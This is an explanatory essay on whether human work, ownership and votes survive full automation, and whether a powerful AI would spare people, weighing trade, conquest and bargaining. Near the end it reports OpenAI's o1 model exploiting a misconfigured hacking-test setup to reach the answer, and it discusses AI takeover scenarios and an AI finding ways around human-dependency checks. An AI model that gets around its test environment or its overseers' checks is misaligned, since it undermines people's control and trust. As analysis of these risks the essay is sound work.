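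Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that customers value partly because a human is involved. A farmer cared only about the plowed field, so anything that plowed it could replace the horse. Imas argues that people differ from horses only if replacing the person makes the product less valuable. This could apply to one part of a job. Software might handle a doctor's paperwork and find the right diagnosis, while patients pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

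Imas begins an essay, part of which appears as MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), with Starbucks. The technology to make coffee with far fewer workers has existed for years, and the company automated much of the work. After its chief executive concluded that customers valued hospitality, it decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The example shows that automation can go too far for customers, but Starbucks also changed its seats and cups, so the example can't show how much the baristas were worth.

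Potential demand for services provided by people is large. The United States has about 3.7 million schoolteachers, so making every class a fifth smaller would take a quarter more, or over 900,000 people. It is harder to predict whether richer families would pay for human teachers instead of excellent AI tutors.

#### What do customers actually pay?

Surveys suggest a strong preference for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person than for an AI's. Experiments in which people spend real money give more mixed results.

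Imas described one such experiment on Patel's podcast. Participants bid on an art print that some believed was by an artist and others by an AI. When only one copy existed, those who believed it was by an artist bid much more. When there were 500 copies, their bids were much lower, but the number of copies made no difference to bids from those who believed it was by an AI. Imas thinks participants were paying for a connection with the artist, which copying weakened.

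Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of the same AI-written short story but told only some of them that an AI had written it. Those who were told rated the story lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and time to read the ending as those who believed the author was human.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared human and AI designers of simple computer games. The human designers gave instructions to an AI coding agent and had three rounds to test and improve each game. In the AI-only version, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and couldn't test the result. Other participants then stated how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plain version, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

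They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Professionals in creative industries did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI. Before seeing the AI's ideas, both groups had expected their own games to sell for more.

Telling customers who had designed each game did not significantly change how much more they were willing to pay for an AI's game. The premium was 6.8 cents when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling them that their payment would go to the human designer also made no difference.

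This is evidence against a general premium for human design, but the test was narrow. An AI wrote the code for every game, including the "human" ones. Customers spent small sums on a minute of play and never got to know the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann question how far their results apply to markets such as music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money. The results fit Imas's explanation fairly well, since a game by a stranger offers little connection to anyone.

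Any premium for human-made products also depends on customers knowing who made them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a person or an AI. People thought their own favorite was by a person 76.6% of the time, while others thought the same pictures were by a person 54.6% of the time. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose a favorite that an AI had made.

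Someone who wants human work may therefore pay for a machine's work by mistake, unless sellers label products honestly. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for verifying such labels. According to the paper, the claim that labels of human origin raise what customers will pay is "supported in bounded domains", meaning the evidence covers only some kinds of product.

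Most of these studies concern art and entertainment. Care may be different, because a nurse or therapist forms a relationship with the patient. Imas says economists lack the data to tell which jobs are relational, and suggests asking people how much they would pay for a service with and without a human in each part of it.

#### Therapists and chess players

Restrepo, the economist who ties wages to the cost of compute, doubts that people would still prefer human care if the alternative were good enough. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI performed like the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. Restrepo also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked "the human touch". If a machine can make up for that lack by being better in other ways, the premium for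 human care has a limit.

This argument is strong where people mainly want a result, such as a cured child. It is weaker for sport, where the audience comes to watch people compete, and a better performance by a machine doesn't replace that. Chess programs have been able to beat the world champion since the late 1990s, and a phone can now do it, but people still follow human tournaments.

Chess also shows that such a preference may support few people. Millions can watch the same match, so a few players get most of the prize money and attention. Many others earn their money by teaching. Jobs that serve one customer at a time, such as coaching or nursing, could employ far more people than jobs that serve a whole audience, but customers might come to prefer Restrepo's tireless AI for them.

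#### Could human service become a large part of the economy?

Patel mainly worries that money would leak out of any economy in which people serve one another. A barista spends part of each paycheck on goods that machines make, and the machines don't buy coffee. Suppose everyone spends 30 cents of each dollar on human service and the rest on machine-made goods, and nobody invests. Wages then make up 30% of all spending. If people spend only one cent of each dollar on human service, wages make up 1%.

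Even 1% of a much larger economy could be a lot of money, but the people who earned it would have to outbid machines for land and energy.

Imas points out that economists have underestimated the demand for labor before. In the early 19th century, Ricardo came to fear that machines would leave workers without jobs. Machines took over much of the work of that time, but goods became cheaper and people spent more on services. In 2026, the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs was close to the record high set in 2000.

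Trammell replies that no product has yet been fully automated, because people still do much of the work of making the machines. Across the whole supply chain for US computers and electronics, labor earns about half the income. Past growth is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if machines did everything except the work customers wanted a person to do.

Trammell also compares people today to an economist in medieval Mongolia trying to predict what people would buy once machines could do most work. The economist might have assumed that people would soon have enough yogurt, tents and horses and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented far more things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects machines to keep producing new goods, though he thinks either outcome is possible.

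The people with the most money may also be the least interested in buying services from humans. Suppose two people start with equal wealth, which earns 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half of the return on those services and reinvests the rest. After 50 years the first holds about 91% of their combined wealth. The second spends about 11 times as much on human workers as at the start, but those workers have to compete for land and materials with a far richer investor who doesn't need them.

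Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake and notes that rich industrialists have often given their money away. Trammell accepts this but points out that death and careless heirs have helped break up large fortunes. If people could live much longer or set up trusts that kept reinvesting, more wealth might stay with those who saved the most.

### Can people live on what they own?

Unlike horses, people can own land, homes, companies and machines, and earn an income from them without working. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, while living standards rose sharply. They expect most people to live on investments, rent and government payments.

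The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to help bring this future about as soon as possible. Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the essay's more optimistic assumptions, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but only citizens qualify for most state benefits. Citizens can retire early at 50, with a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues expect AI workers to play the role of the migrants, with thousands of robots for every person.

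They also calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could afford to pay every adult over $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would cost about $40 trillion, which is more than the country now produces in a year but only about 13% of an economy ten times as large.

How a person fares depends on what they owned beforehand. Suppose four neighbors each earn $40,000 a year and need $15,000 to live. Machines then cut their pay to $4,000, while the total value of companies rises tenfold. Investments return 5% a year.

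| Savings before automation | Yearly return afterward | Total income, including $4,000 in pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4,000 |
| $22,000 in a fund that owns a share of every company | $11,000 | $15,000 |
| $100,000 in the same fund | $50,000 | $54,000 |
| $100,000 in companies that do not grow | $5,000 | $9,000 |

The neighbor with $100,000 in the broad fund ends up richer without needing a job. The neighbor with no savings is $11,000 short, and would still be $3,500 short if machines halved the cost of living to $7,500, even though society as a whole had become much richer. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own almost nothing could lead dreary lives or even starve, though they consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

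Such people are common. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, says that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). Many others have most of their wealth in a house. Patel argues that a house is a poor investment for this purpose, because its value comes largely from being near other people, and a robot factory doesn't need to be near people. If Barnett is right about scarce land, land in general could become extremely valuable, but a small suburban plot may not be the land machines need most.

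The last row of the table shows a further risk. Savers would have to own the companies that grew, but some of the fastest-growing ones have been private. Trammell thinks this is manageable, because private companies make up well under 20% of the value of US companies, excluding tiny ones, and the leading AI companies will probably go public soon. He adds that if machines were productive enough to replace most workers, investments would pay so well that even small savings could buy a lot, though neither point helps people with nothing to invest.

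People in poor countries could be worse off. Patel doubts that Nigeria owns much of the companies that make AI or its chips. If the gains from AI spread as widely as those from electricity did, owning ordinary shares in many companies would be enough to benefit. If a few companies kept most of the gains, a poor country that had not bought their shares early could lose its export industries and receive little in return.

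### Would voters protect people who can't earn?

People can vote for benefits, taxes and laws that reserve certain jobs for humans, such as a requirement that judges be human. Barnett and colleagues expect voters to share the gains widely. They point out that social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of national income in the early 20th century to 15–35% today, despite opposition from many rich people whose taxes it raised. They also note that as machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments outlawed most child labor and built schools.

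Governments had other reasons to help the people in these examples. Educated children became more productive workers and paid more tax. Most welfare recipients had worked, would work later, or belonged to families with workers. The trend therefore doesn't show how governments would treat a population whose work they never expected to need.

The speed of job losses may affect the political response. Imas cites the political scientist Andy Hall, who argues that even a 2% rise in unemployment changes politics completely. Imas also notes that governments spent heavily and quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Slower losses may attract less help. US telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their operators with machines that already existed. Many operators ended up in worse-paid jobs, without a sudden crisis to prompt the government to act.

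The form of the help matters too. Imas worries that people who depended on a government check would be at the mercy of whoever was in power, and prefers giving everyone a share of companies. In Alaska, for example, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, to $1,022. Most Alaskans also had wages, so the cut was not a disaster. Shares held in each person's name would be harder to take away, although a government could still tax or seize them.

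Trammell points out that a government could raise money with a broad tax, buy shares in many companies and give the shares away. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land or minerals, and distributing its returns. Either method would turn people who own nothing into owners, but voters would have to adopt it while they still had the power to.

#### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that people could lose that power. They compare AI to oil. Governments that get most of their money from oil often invest little in schools, health or fair courts, because their income depends less on a productive population. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose their reason to invest in people in the same way.

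Suppose it costs a government $150,000 to educate a child, who later pays $300,000 more in taxes because of that education. Even a selfish ruler has a reason to educate the child, because the government gains $150,000. If an AI takes the job the child would have done, the extra taxes disappear and educating the child loses $150,000. Schooling then depends on the ruler's goodwill or on voters who can remove the ruler.

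Some oil-producing countries also show that the curse is avoidable. Norway had a strong democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and it has saved much of the money in a fund for its citizens. Qatar is not a democracy, but it has shared its gas income generously with its citizens, although they are few and migrants do most of the work. These cases suggest that institutions are more likely to protect people if they are already strong when the new income arrives.

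Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond government in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to keep them running. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who could strike, resign or refuse an order. As AI takes over these roles, people lose their influence and the protection that came from being needed.

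On this view, people could lose control without any AI rebelling or any company intending it. Each step might look sensible on its own, such as a ministry using AI to process claims more cheaply or an army using it to avoid casualties. Changes in one area could speed up changes in another, for instance if AI companies used their profits to lobby for weaker rules. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making each AI obey its user would not be enough to prevent this.

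Some objections to this argument are reasonable. Citizens could also use AI to check official decisions or to organize. A vote also counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, as the political influence of retired people shows. But elections matter only if the losers leave office. A ruler who wants to ignore an election today needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate. If machines did their work, the ruler would need far fewer people, so voters would need some other way to enforce the result.

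### Would competition punish countries that support people?

Even a country whose citizens kept control might face pressure from rivals that spent less on people. On Patel's podcast, Imas mentioned laws and licensing rules that keep people in certain jobs regardless of how well they do them. Trammell thinks such rules are temporary, because much more efficient political systems run by AI would probably outcompete the others.

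The size of this pressure depends on how the cost of supporting people changes as the economy grows. Suppose a country that invests all its output grows by 10% a year, and that growth falls in proportion to the share it doesn't invest. A country that always spends 20% of its output on its citizens then grows by 8% a year. After 100 years, a rival that started at the same size and spent nothing on its citizens would have an economy about six times as large.

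Now suppose the country spends a fixed amount on its citizens, enough for a comfortable life by today's standards. This costs 20% of output at first, but only 0.1% once the economy is 200 times as large. At that point the country grows by 9.99% a year, and in another 100 years its rival would gain less than 1% on it. A country therefore loses much more ground to competitors by sharing a constant part of its growth than by guaranteeing a fixed standard of living. With the guarantee, citizens would be comfortable but own a shrinking part of the world's wealth.

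The calculation leaves out land. A country that spends little on its citizens might still give up valuable sites for solar panels and factories by reserving them for homes and farms. The calculation also assumes that a larger economy is a threat. Today rich countries with generous welfare systems coexist with larger economies that spend less, partly because conquest is costly and treaties offer some protection. A much larger rival with automated weapons might end this coexistence, as might a small early lead in a race to build them.

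Countries could agree to limit such competition, as they have limited some kinds of weapons. Each would need to know that the others were keeping the agreement, and the countries furthest ahead would have the least reason to sign.

### Which differences would last?

| Difference from horses | What it needs in order to last |
|---|---|
| People can do some work better or more cheaply than machines | Machines that stay limited or expensive |
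| Some customers want a human | Customers with money, and honest labels |
| People own land and companies | Courts and police that protect ownership |
| People can vote and make law | Governments that obey the result |

A preference for humans is more durable than an advantage in skill, because a machine that becomes a better therapist or musician still won't be a person. A parent may want to hear their own child play the piano even if a machine plays perfectly. Restrepo's argument suggests that this preference may shrink to activities that people value because a human does them, and these may not provide enough paid work for billions of people.

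The preference for human service also supports jobs only if customers can pay. If most people lost their wages and owned nothing, they might still prefer human teachers and nurses but be unable to hire them. Demand for human service would then come mainly from the owners of machines, and would depend on how many owners there were and how they spent their money.

Ownership can last for centuries, but only where the law protects it, and the law has sometimes failed people with little power. Governments have taken land from indigenous peoples, and revolutions have taken it from aristocrats. Even if horses had owned their pastures, they would have needed courts willing to enforce their claims.

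Political power supports the other protections, since governments write the laws on property, labeling and benefits. But Drago and Laine expect that power to weaken as people's work loses value. Timing could therefore matter a great deal, because people would have much more to bargain with while employers and states still needed them. If they obtained shares in the new wealth and reliable checks on their governments before their work became worthless, they would enter an automated economy with protections that no horse had.

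## If humans had nothing to sell, would powerful AI keep them?

Shares, pensions and votes protect people only while courts, officials and police enforce them. If the most powerful AI systems answered to nobody, and machines did every kind of work for less than people could, people would survive only if those systems had some other reason to keep them alive. Arguments about whether they would have one often begin by comparing humans to ants.

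### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, thinks this reply wrongly assumes that ants have nothing people want, or that people could simply take what ants have. Ants could mostly offer work, and people who attacked a nest would get no work from it, only some dirt and a few crumbs.

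Grace estimates what a colony's work might cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if the food is sugar. Grace raises the payment to $5 because foraging ants usually gather more than they eat. Meat ants take weeks to strip a dead animal. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal, they carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs that might fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. So a colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, which would pay a human cleaner earning $35 an hour for less than nine minutes.

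The estimate is rough because it combines the food needs of an imaginary colony with the speed of a real species whose colonies may be a different size. It also ignores customers' objections to eating near ants. But cleaning floors is one of the tasks where ants have the least advantage. They could also clean the insides of pipes, check walls for leaks or dig a tunnel for a cable. Farmers have used ants to control other insects since about AD 400.

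Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell a colony what to clean or what it would earn. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. Even a simple message would help both sides. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen at once, the ants would live and the household would save the cost of poison. AI systems can talk to people, so Grace thinks this barrier would not apply to them. An AI might have ideas that no human could follow, but it would not need to explain them to ask someone to move out of the way.

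Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything people do, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. At that point people would be less useful to AI than ants could be to people if ants and people could talk. Grace adds that AI could become very powerful long before then, so people might still have niche uses for a while.

Several readers objected that ants are really limited by their ability to think. An ant can walk through a wall cavity, but it doesn't know what a leaking pipe is or why anyone would want to hear about one, and sharing a language with us would not change that. People might have the same trouble understanding tasks set by a far more capable AI.

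People in Bali may have traded with ants. The writer David Abram saw his hosts there put out small portions of rice each day at the corners of their buildings. Ants carried the rice away, and Abram guessed that the gifts kept them from coming indoors. But his hostess had told him the rice was for the household spirits, and feeding ants tends to produce more ants.

### Owning animals instead of paying them

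The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave Grace a more serious reply, pointing out that people already communicate with many useful animals but still don't trade with them. Dogs, for example, understand commands and rewards. The dog that plays Lassie may earn its trainer millions and get a biscuit in return. People can also breed more obedient dogs if the ones they have won't do what they want.

Gwern argues that bees don't trade honey for a hive, because beekeepers breed the bees for their own purposes, move them around the country, subdue them with smoke, replace much of their honey with cheap syrup and kill queens that don't suit them. Unlike a seller, the bees can't refuse a bad offer and look for a better buyer, so their share depends on what makes the hive most productive for its owner.

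The history of slavery supports Gwern's argument. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and those people had skills the slaveholders wanted and understood what a wage was. Communication made it easier to give orders but did not lead to pay. So an AI that could talk to people and had a use for them might still own them.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people would not even be worth owning. He listed the conditions under which trade with an ant colony would work and argued that the one about efficiency would fail for people and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, because some technology could do any human job with fewer resources. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use human bodies as a source of power. In Yudkowsky's version, the machines could offer people wages to pedal generator bikes, and plenty of people would accept and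 do the job reliably. The machines still wouldn't hire them, because there are better ways to make electricity.

The earlier comparison of wheat and solar panels understates the panels' advantage. Muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy they use into motion, so cyclists who ate all the wheat from a field could generate less than a fortieth of the electricity that solar panels on the same field could, even if they used no energy while resting.

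Pedaling is an easy case for Yudkowsky because it uses only the body's power. His claim also covers every other human ability, including judgment and dexterity. Nobody has shown that machines can match all of these with fewer resources, so his claim is a prediction about what a superintelligence could invent.

### When taking pays better than trading

If the prediction is right, comparative advantage still holds, as the earlier pay examples showed, so the AI would still do better by trading with people than by leaving them alone. But a powerful AI would have a third choice besides those two.

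Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates the gains from trade using two countries that need hot dogs and buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania, but it can get what it needs with 25 hours of work instead of 26 by trading some of its buns for Sylvania's hot dogs.

Now suppose that Sylvania's land would save Freedonia eight hours of work, and that taking and holding it would cost three.

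| What Freedonia does | Hours it saves |
|---|---|
| Leaves Sylvania alone | 0 |
| Trades | 1 |
| Takes the land | 5 |

The added numbers are invented, but the theorem compares only the first two rows. A stronger party with no scruples prefers trade only if the gain from trading exceeds the value of what it could seize minus the cost of seizing it.

The story of conquered Portugal made the same point. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* calls what each side gets without a deal its outside option, which for a conquered country may be death. The essay also corrects a point in Yudkowsky's version, noting that Ricardo's model does imply that Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans. But they could have grown even richer by taking the land, and a conqueror may take both the land and the labor.

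People might use some resources better than an AI could. For example, they might turn a little sunlight into something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same sunlight. Even then, an AI strong enough to take the sunlight could probably force people to make that product.

An AI can gain far more by taking a person's resources than by trading with them. In the cat-video example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, buying a video saves the AI 10 joules, while taking the energy the person used to make it would gain the AI 10,000. According to the essay, the AI might still not take the energy if its own motives stopped it or if it expected to lose more in the long run by doing so.

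#### Did Europeans trade with Native Americans or rob them?

People who think powerful groups don't bother to trade with weak ones often cite the European conquest of the Americas. Critics answer that Europeans and Native Americans traded intensively for centuries. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from Native hunters, Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum (beads made from shells) as legal currency, and settlers and governments bought large areas of land. Those who cite the conquest reply that the trade was small compared with the theft.

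Both accounts fit the same history. Native hunters had skills and knowledge of the forest that European merchants lacked, and the fur trade needed the forest to stay standing. Settlers who wanted farms needed the land but had much less use for the people on it. Many land sales also took place under threat, so calling them trade can be generous. Trade did not give the Cherokee lasting protection once the stronger side wanted something else more. They had farms, a written constitution and a favorable ruling from the US Supreme Court in 1832, but federal troops still forced most of them west in 1838.

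The example is also a reason not to treat today's mutual benefit as permanent. The terms Native nations could get depended on how much Europeans needed them as suppliers and allies, and that need changed within a few generations.

### Why some horses survived

If people couldn't rely on trade, an AI would need another reason to leave them alone. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the remaining horses are mostly there because people like them, though a few stayed useful. On this view, people living beside a superintelligence would have to be useful to it or loved by it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither.

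They note that a human population fall on the same scale, more than 80%, would be the worst event in human history. An 80% fall would leave 1.6 billion of today's 8 billion people. Their description of the horses' decline as a surge in deaths is misleading, because most of the decline came from farmers breeding fewer horses. The human population could also shrink without killings, if people could not afford children. That would still be a catastrophe, but a slower one that people would have more time to resist.

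Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people's fondness for horses might not have saved even this many if technology had gone further. If someone sold artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate, many riders would switch. An AI that enjoyed human company might similarly design companions it enjoyed more. This depends on what the AI likes. Someone who loves riding could be happy with a good copy of a horse, but not someone who loves a particular old mare.

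### Would sparing people cost too little to matter?

Many people hope that a superintelligence would not need Earth because it would have the whole solar system to use. Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up by leaving Earth alone. Earth's radius is about 6.4 million meters and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion meters, so the planet catches (6.4 million ÷ 300 billion)² of the Sun's light. The AI would have to leave that fraction of its collector surface open, or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

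Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but most people can't get it from him. They couldn't sell him a cookie for $77 either, even if he valued the cookie that highly, because he could buy one elsewhere for less.

An AI wouldn't have a motive to keep people alive just because doing so took few resources. If it did want to, it would hardly need a large solar system. Eight billion bodies running on 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food takes far more. Without that wish, the AI would have a reason to refuse even if people needed very little.

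Readers thought Arnault was a poor example for Yudkowsky's argument. Comments under the essay estimate that he has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.06% of his $170 billion fortune. That is over a million times the fraction needed to spare Earth, so an AI as generous as Arnault could easily spare it if people were one of its causes. But billionaires choose their causes, which for Arnault include rebuilding Notre-Dame, and Yudkowsky's defenders expect an AI to choose stranger ones.

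Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a superintelligence might care about people a little. People already exist, which gives them at least one advantage over the countless other things it could care about. One reply in the comments is that caring a little is different from caring enough. Suppose an AI would pay $1 to keep someone alive. That might be enough while the planet provides air, food and a livable climate for free. But if the AI were taking the planet apart for materials, it would have to build that person a sealed home in space, which would cost more than a dollar.

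Sparing people would also take a much larger share of an AI's resources in the early years, when it had the least and could not yet work on a large scale in space. People now use about a third of the world's land for farming. Even if all 8 billion lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, with about 1,300 to the square kilometer, their homes and towns would take up about 6 million square kilometers, or 4% of all land, before counting the farms. An AI that needed sites on Earth for power plants and factories would give up several percent of what it had, far more than a few parts in 10 billion.

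An AI might also stop growing once it had enough, but Yudkowsky thinks the market would work against this. If OpenAI built an AI that wandered off into the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers reward persistence because it solves hard problems. During a 2024 hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the program it had to break into had failed to start. It used a mistake in the test system's setup to start a new copy of the program and got the answer that way. This is weak evidence that a far more capable AI would want all the sunlight, but it shows that training can produce systems that don't give up at the first obstacle.

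Another suggestion in the comments is that an AI might spare people to show other superintelligences it might one day meet, perhaps from other stars, that it treated its makers decently. The objection is that those superintelligences might see people as too weak to count as partners, and harming people would then reveal little about how the AI treated its equals.

### Could people make it too expensive to harm them?

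Matthew Barnett thinks conflict would usually be a bad deal for the AI. People fight very hard against anyone trying to kill them, so an AI that wanted their resources would have to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose in the fighting. He has estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI with goals unlike ours directly causes human extinction, assuming that AI transforms the economy this century.

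His reasoning resembles a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. War destroys resources, so there should be some division of them that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose people and an AI are competing for resources worth 100. If the AI goes to war, it can expect to get 100 times its chance of winning, minus its losses from fighting. It should accept any peace that gives it more than that, so the most people can hope for is 100 minus that amount.

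| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | What it expects from war | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

Every row has a deal, but people may not be able to live on it. If they needed resources worth 5 to feed everyone, most of them would starve under the settlement in the last row. In the model, people's share depends on how much damage they can do and not on how much they need.

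Deals also may not last. An AI whose power was growing could sign a treaty while in the second row and be in the third a few years later. People would know this and might prefer to fight early. Wars can start this way even when both sides would do better with peace. A treaty would be safer if people kept the means to punish a breach, such as control of something the AI could not easily rebuild. But they probably could not threaten enough damage to an AI spread over many sites.

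Making a deal with a weaker enemy, such as mosquitoes, might be easier than destroying it. If mosquitoes could keep an agreement, people might give them stored cattle blood in return for never biting a human again. Eradicating all the mosquitoes that bite people would be difficult and might harm other wildlife. But better technology could make eradication easy. Those who expect such deals to last have to explain why keeping them would become easier as quickly as eradication would.

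### What evolution suggests

One hopeful argument uses evolutionary biology and game theory. Species that could harm each other often end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among them, although the wolves could easily eat their young. This is probably because the wolves drive off other predators, and the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism.

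The power gap between people and honeybees is much larger than the one between monkeys and wolves. People could kill off honeybees if they tried, but they have good reason to protect them because bees pollinate crops. Someone predicting the bees' future 10,000 years ago might have feared that humans would wipe them out, without guessing that pollination would matter. An AI might likewise discover some use for people that nobody can foresee. Even the possibility could be a reason to keep them, since extinction is irreversible. Economists call this option value, the value of being able to make a choice later.

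Where there is nothing to gain from another species, avoiding it may be enough. People and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, but a swimmer can go somewhere else, and people never notice most plankton. On this argument, greater power makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid it or work with it, so power alone gives no reason to expect a worse outcome than is usual in nature.

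The answer depends on which species people would resemble, which is hard to decide. Counting every species on Earth makes peaceful coexistence look normal, because most species live where humans have little reason to go. But people live on farmland, near rivers and beside power stations, which an expanding AI might also want. They are therefore more like the large land mammals that lost most of their numbers as human farms and towns spread. Greater power would also worsen people's odds if it let the AI get more out of each hectare, because the AI would then give up more by leaving land to them.

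Being useful has not fully protected bees either. The United States had 6 million honeybee colonies in 1947 and has since lost about 3.5 million of them, although farmers still need pollination. Some outcomes that count as mutualism in this argument would amount to an AI farming people. The argument allows for this and includes the point that a house cat, which no longer has to hunt, may live better than its wild ancestors.

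### Humans as a backup

People might have one use even if they did no job better than machines. They don't run on electricity, so a disaster that disabled the machines might spare the people, who could then repair them. In one thought experiment, an AI keeps a small population of caretakers for this purpose, feeding them well and managing them carefully so that they never rebel. The scenario is meant to raise the question of what kind of survival this would be, not to predict the most likely future.

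Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster stopping every machine, and that people kept as a backup could restart the machines one time in ten. Keeping those people would then reduce the yearly chance of permanent failure by 1 in 100,000. To keep them, an AI that wanted to last would use up to that fraction of everything it stood to lose each year. For an AI with a whole planet's resources, that would comfortably support 10,000 people.

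The AI would not need 8 billion people, though. Ten thousand would be 1 in 800,000 of the present population. Machines in sealed vaults, with their own power and spare parts, might do the job more reliably, and they would not organize politically. Human caretakers would be valuable mainly for solving unexpected problems, an ability the AI might destroy if it bred or trained them to be obedient. If it left them free, it would risk sabotage.

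Some people conclude that humans should deliberately build AI systems that can't keep running without human help at certain points. This would give people something to bargain with for as long as the dependence lasted. But a capable AI would have a strong reason to find a way around it, and the companies building the AI would be tempted to remove the human steps themselves to save money.

### Affection

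The remaining hope is that an AI would keep humans because it likes them. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and some observers are encouraged by how kindly they often respond. Intelligent people are not obviously crueler than others, so a more intelligent model might keep this kindness. Skeptics answer that empathy is hard to define even between similar minds, and that nobody knows how to make sure it survives in a mind very different from ours. Kind responses also don't show how a model would act if it had the power to ignore everyone.

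People's treatment of animals gives some support to both sides. They have protected wolves and tigers that earn farmers nothing. But fondness has not stopped people from reshaping the animals they keep. English bulldogs descend from wolves, and their short faces often make it hard to breathe. Owners neuter their pets, choose their mates and decide where they may go. An AI that liked cheerful people might breed them for cheerfulness, or keep a few thousand delightful humans and let the rest die out.

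### Would it be enough to be a well-kept pet?

In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on what might happen if computers took control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Much AI safety research aims to avoid relying on luck by giving AI systems goals that include human welfare.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this would not be good enough, because the pet of a kind owner is still a pet. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does so. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow.

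Being dominated affects how people live even under a kind ruler. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence, as dogs try to please their owners, for fear that it might turn against them. Pettit suggests that people are free if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People could hardly pass that test with a superintelligence.

One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. An AI might instead ask people what they wanted and carry it out, much as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow finds this more promising. However, citizens can vote out a government or, as a last resort, overthrow it, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would follow their wishes only as long as it chose to.

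Engineers might try to build an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow thinks this case is difficult for the theory, and doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a mind much more capable than its designers. A permanent limit would also be dangerous if the designers were wrong about what is good for people, since nobody could correct their mistake.

Sparrow's standard is demanding, but the example of young children supports Sparrow's view that what matters is whether the weaker party has some protection that the stronger one can't remove. Young children depend on parents who could easily overpower them, yet few people would call a loving home a form of slavery. Children grow up, and courts can intervene if parents abuse them.

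Sparrow's argument is about freedom, so it doesn't show that being a pet would be worse than dying out. He accepts that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become pets, but he objects to treating such a future as a success. He concludes that anyone who thinks research could produce a superintelligence has strong reason to want that research stopped, even if the superintelligence would be friendly.
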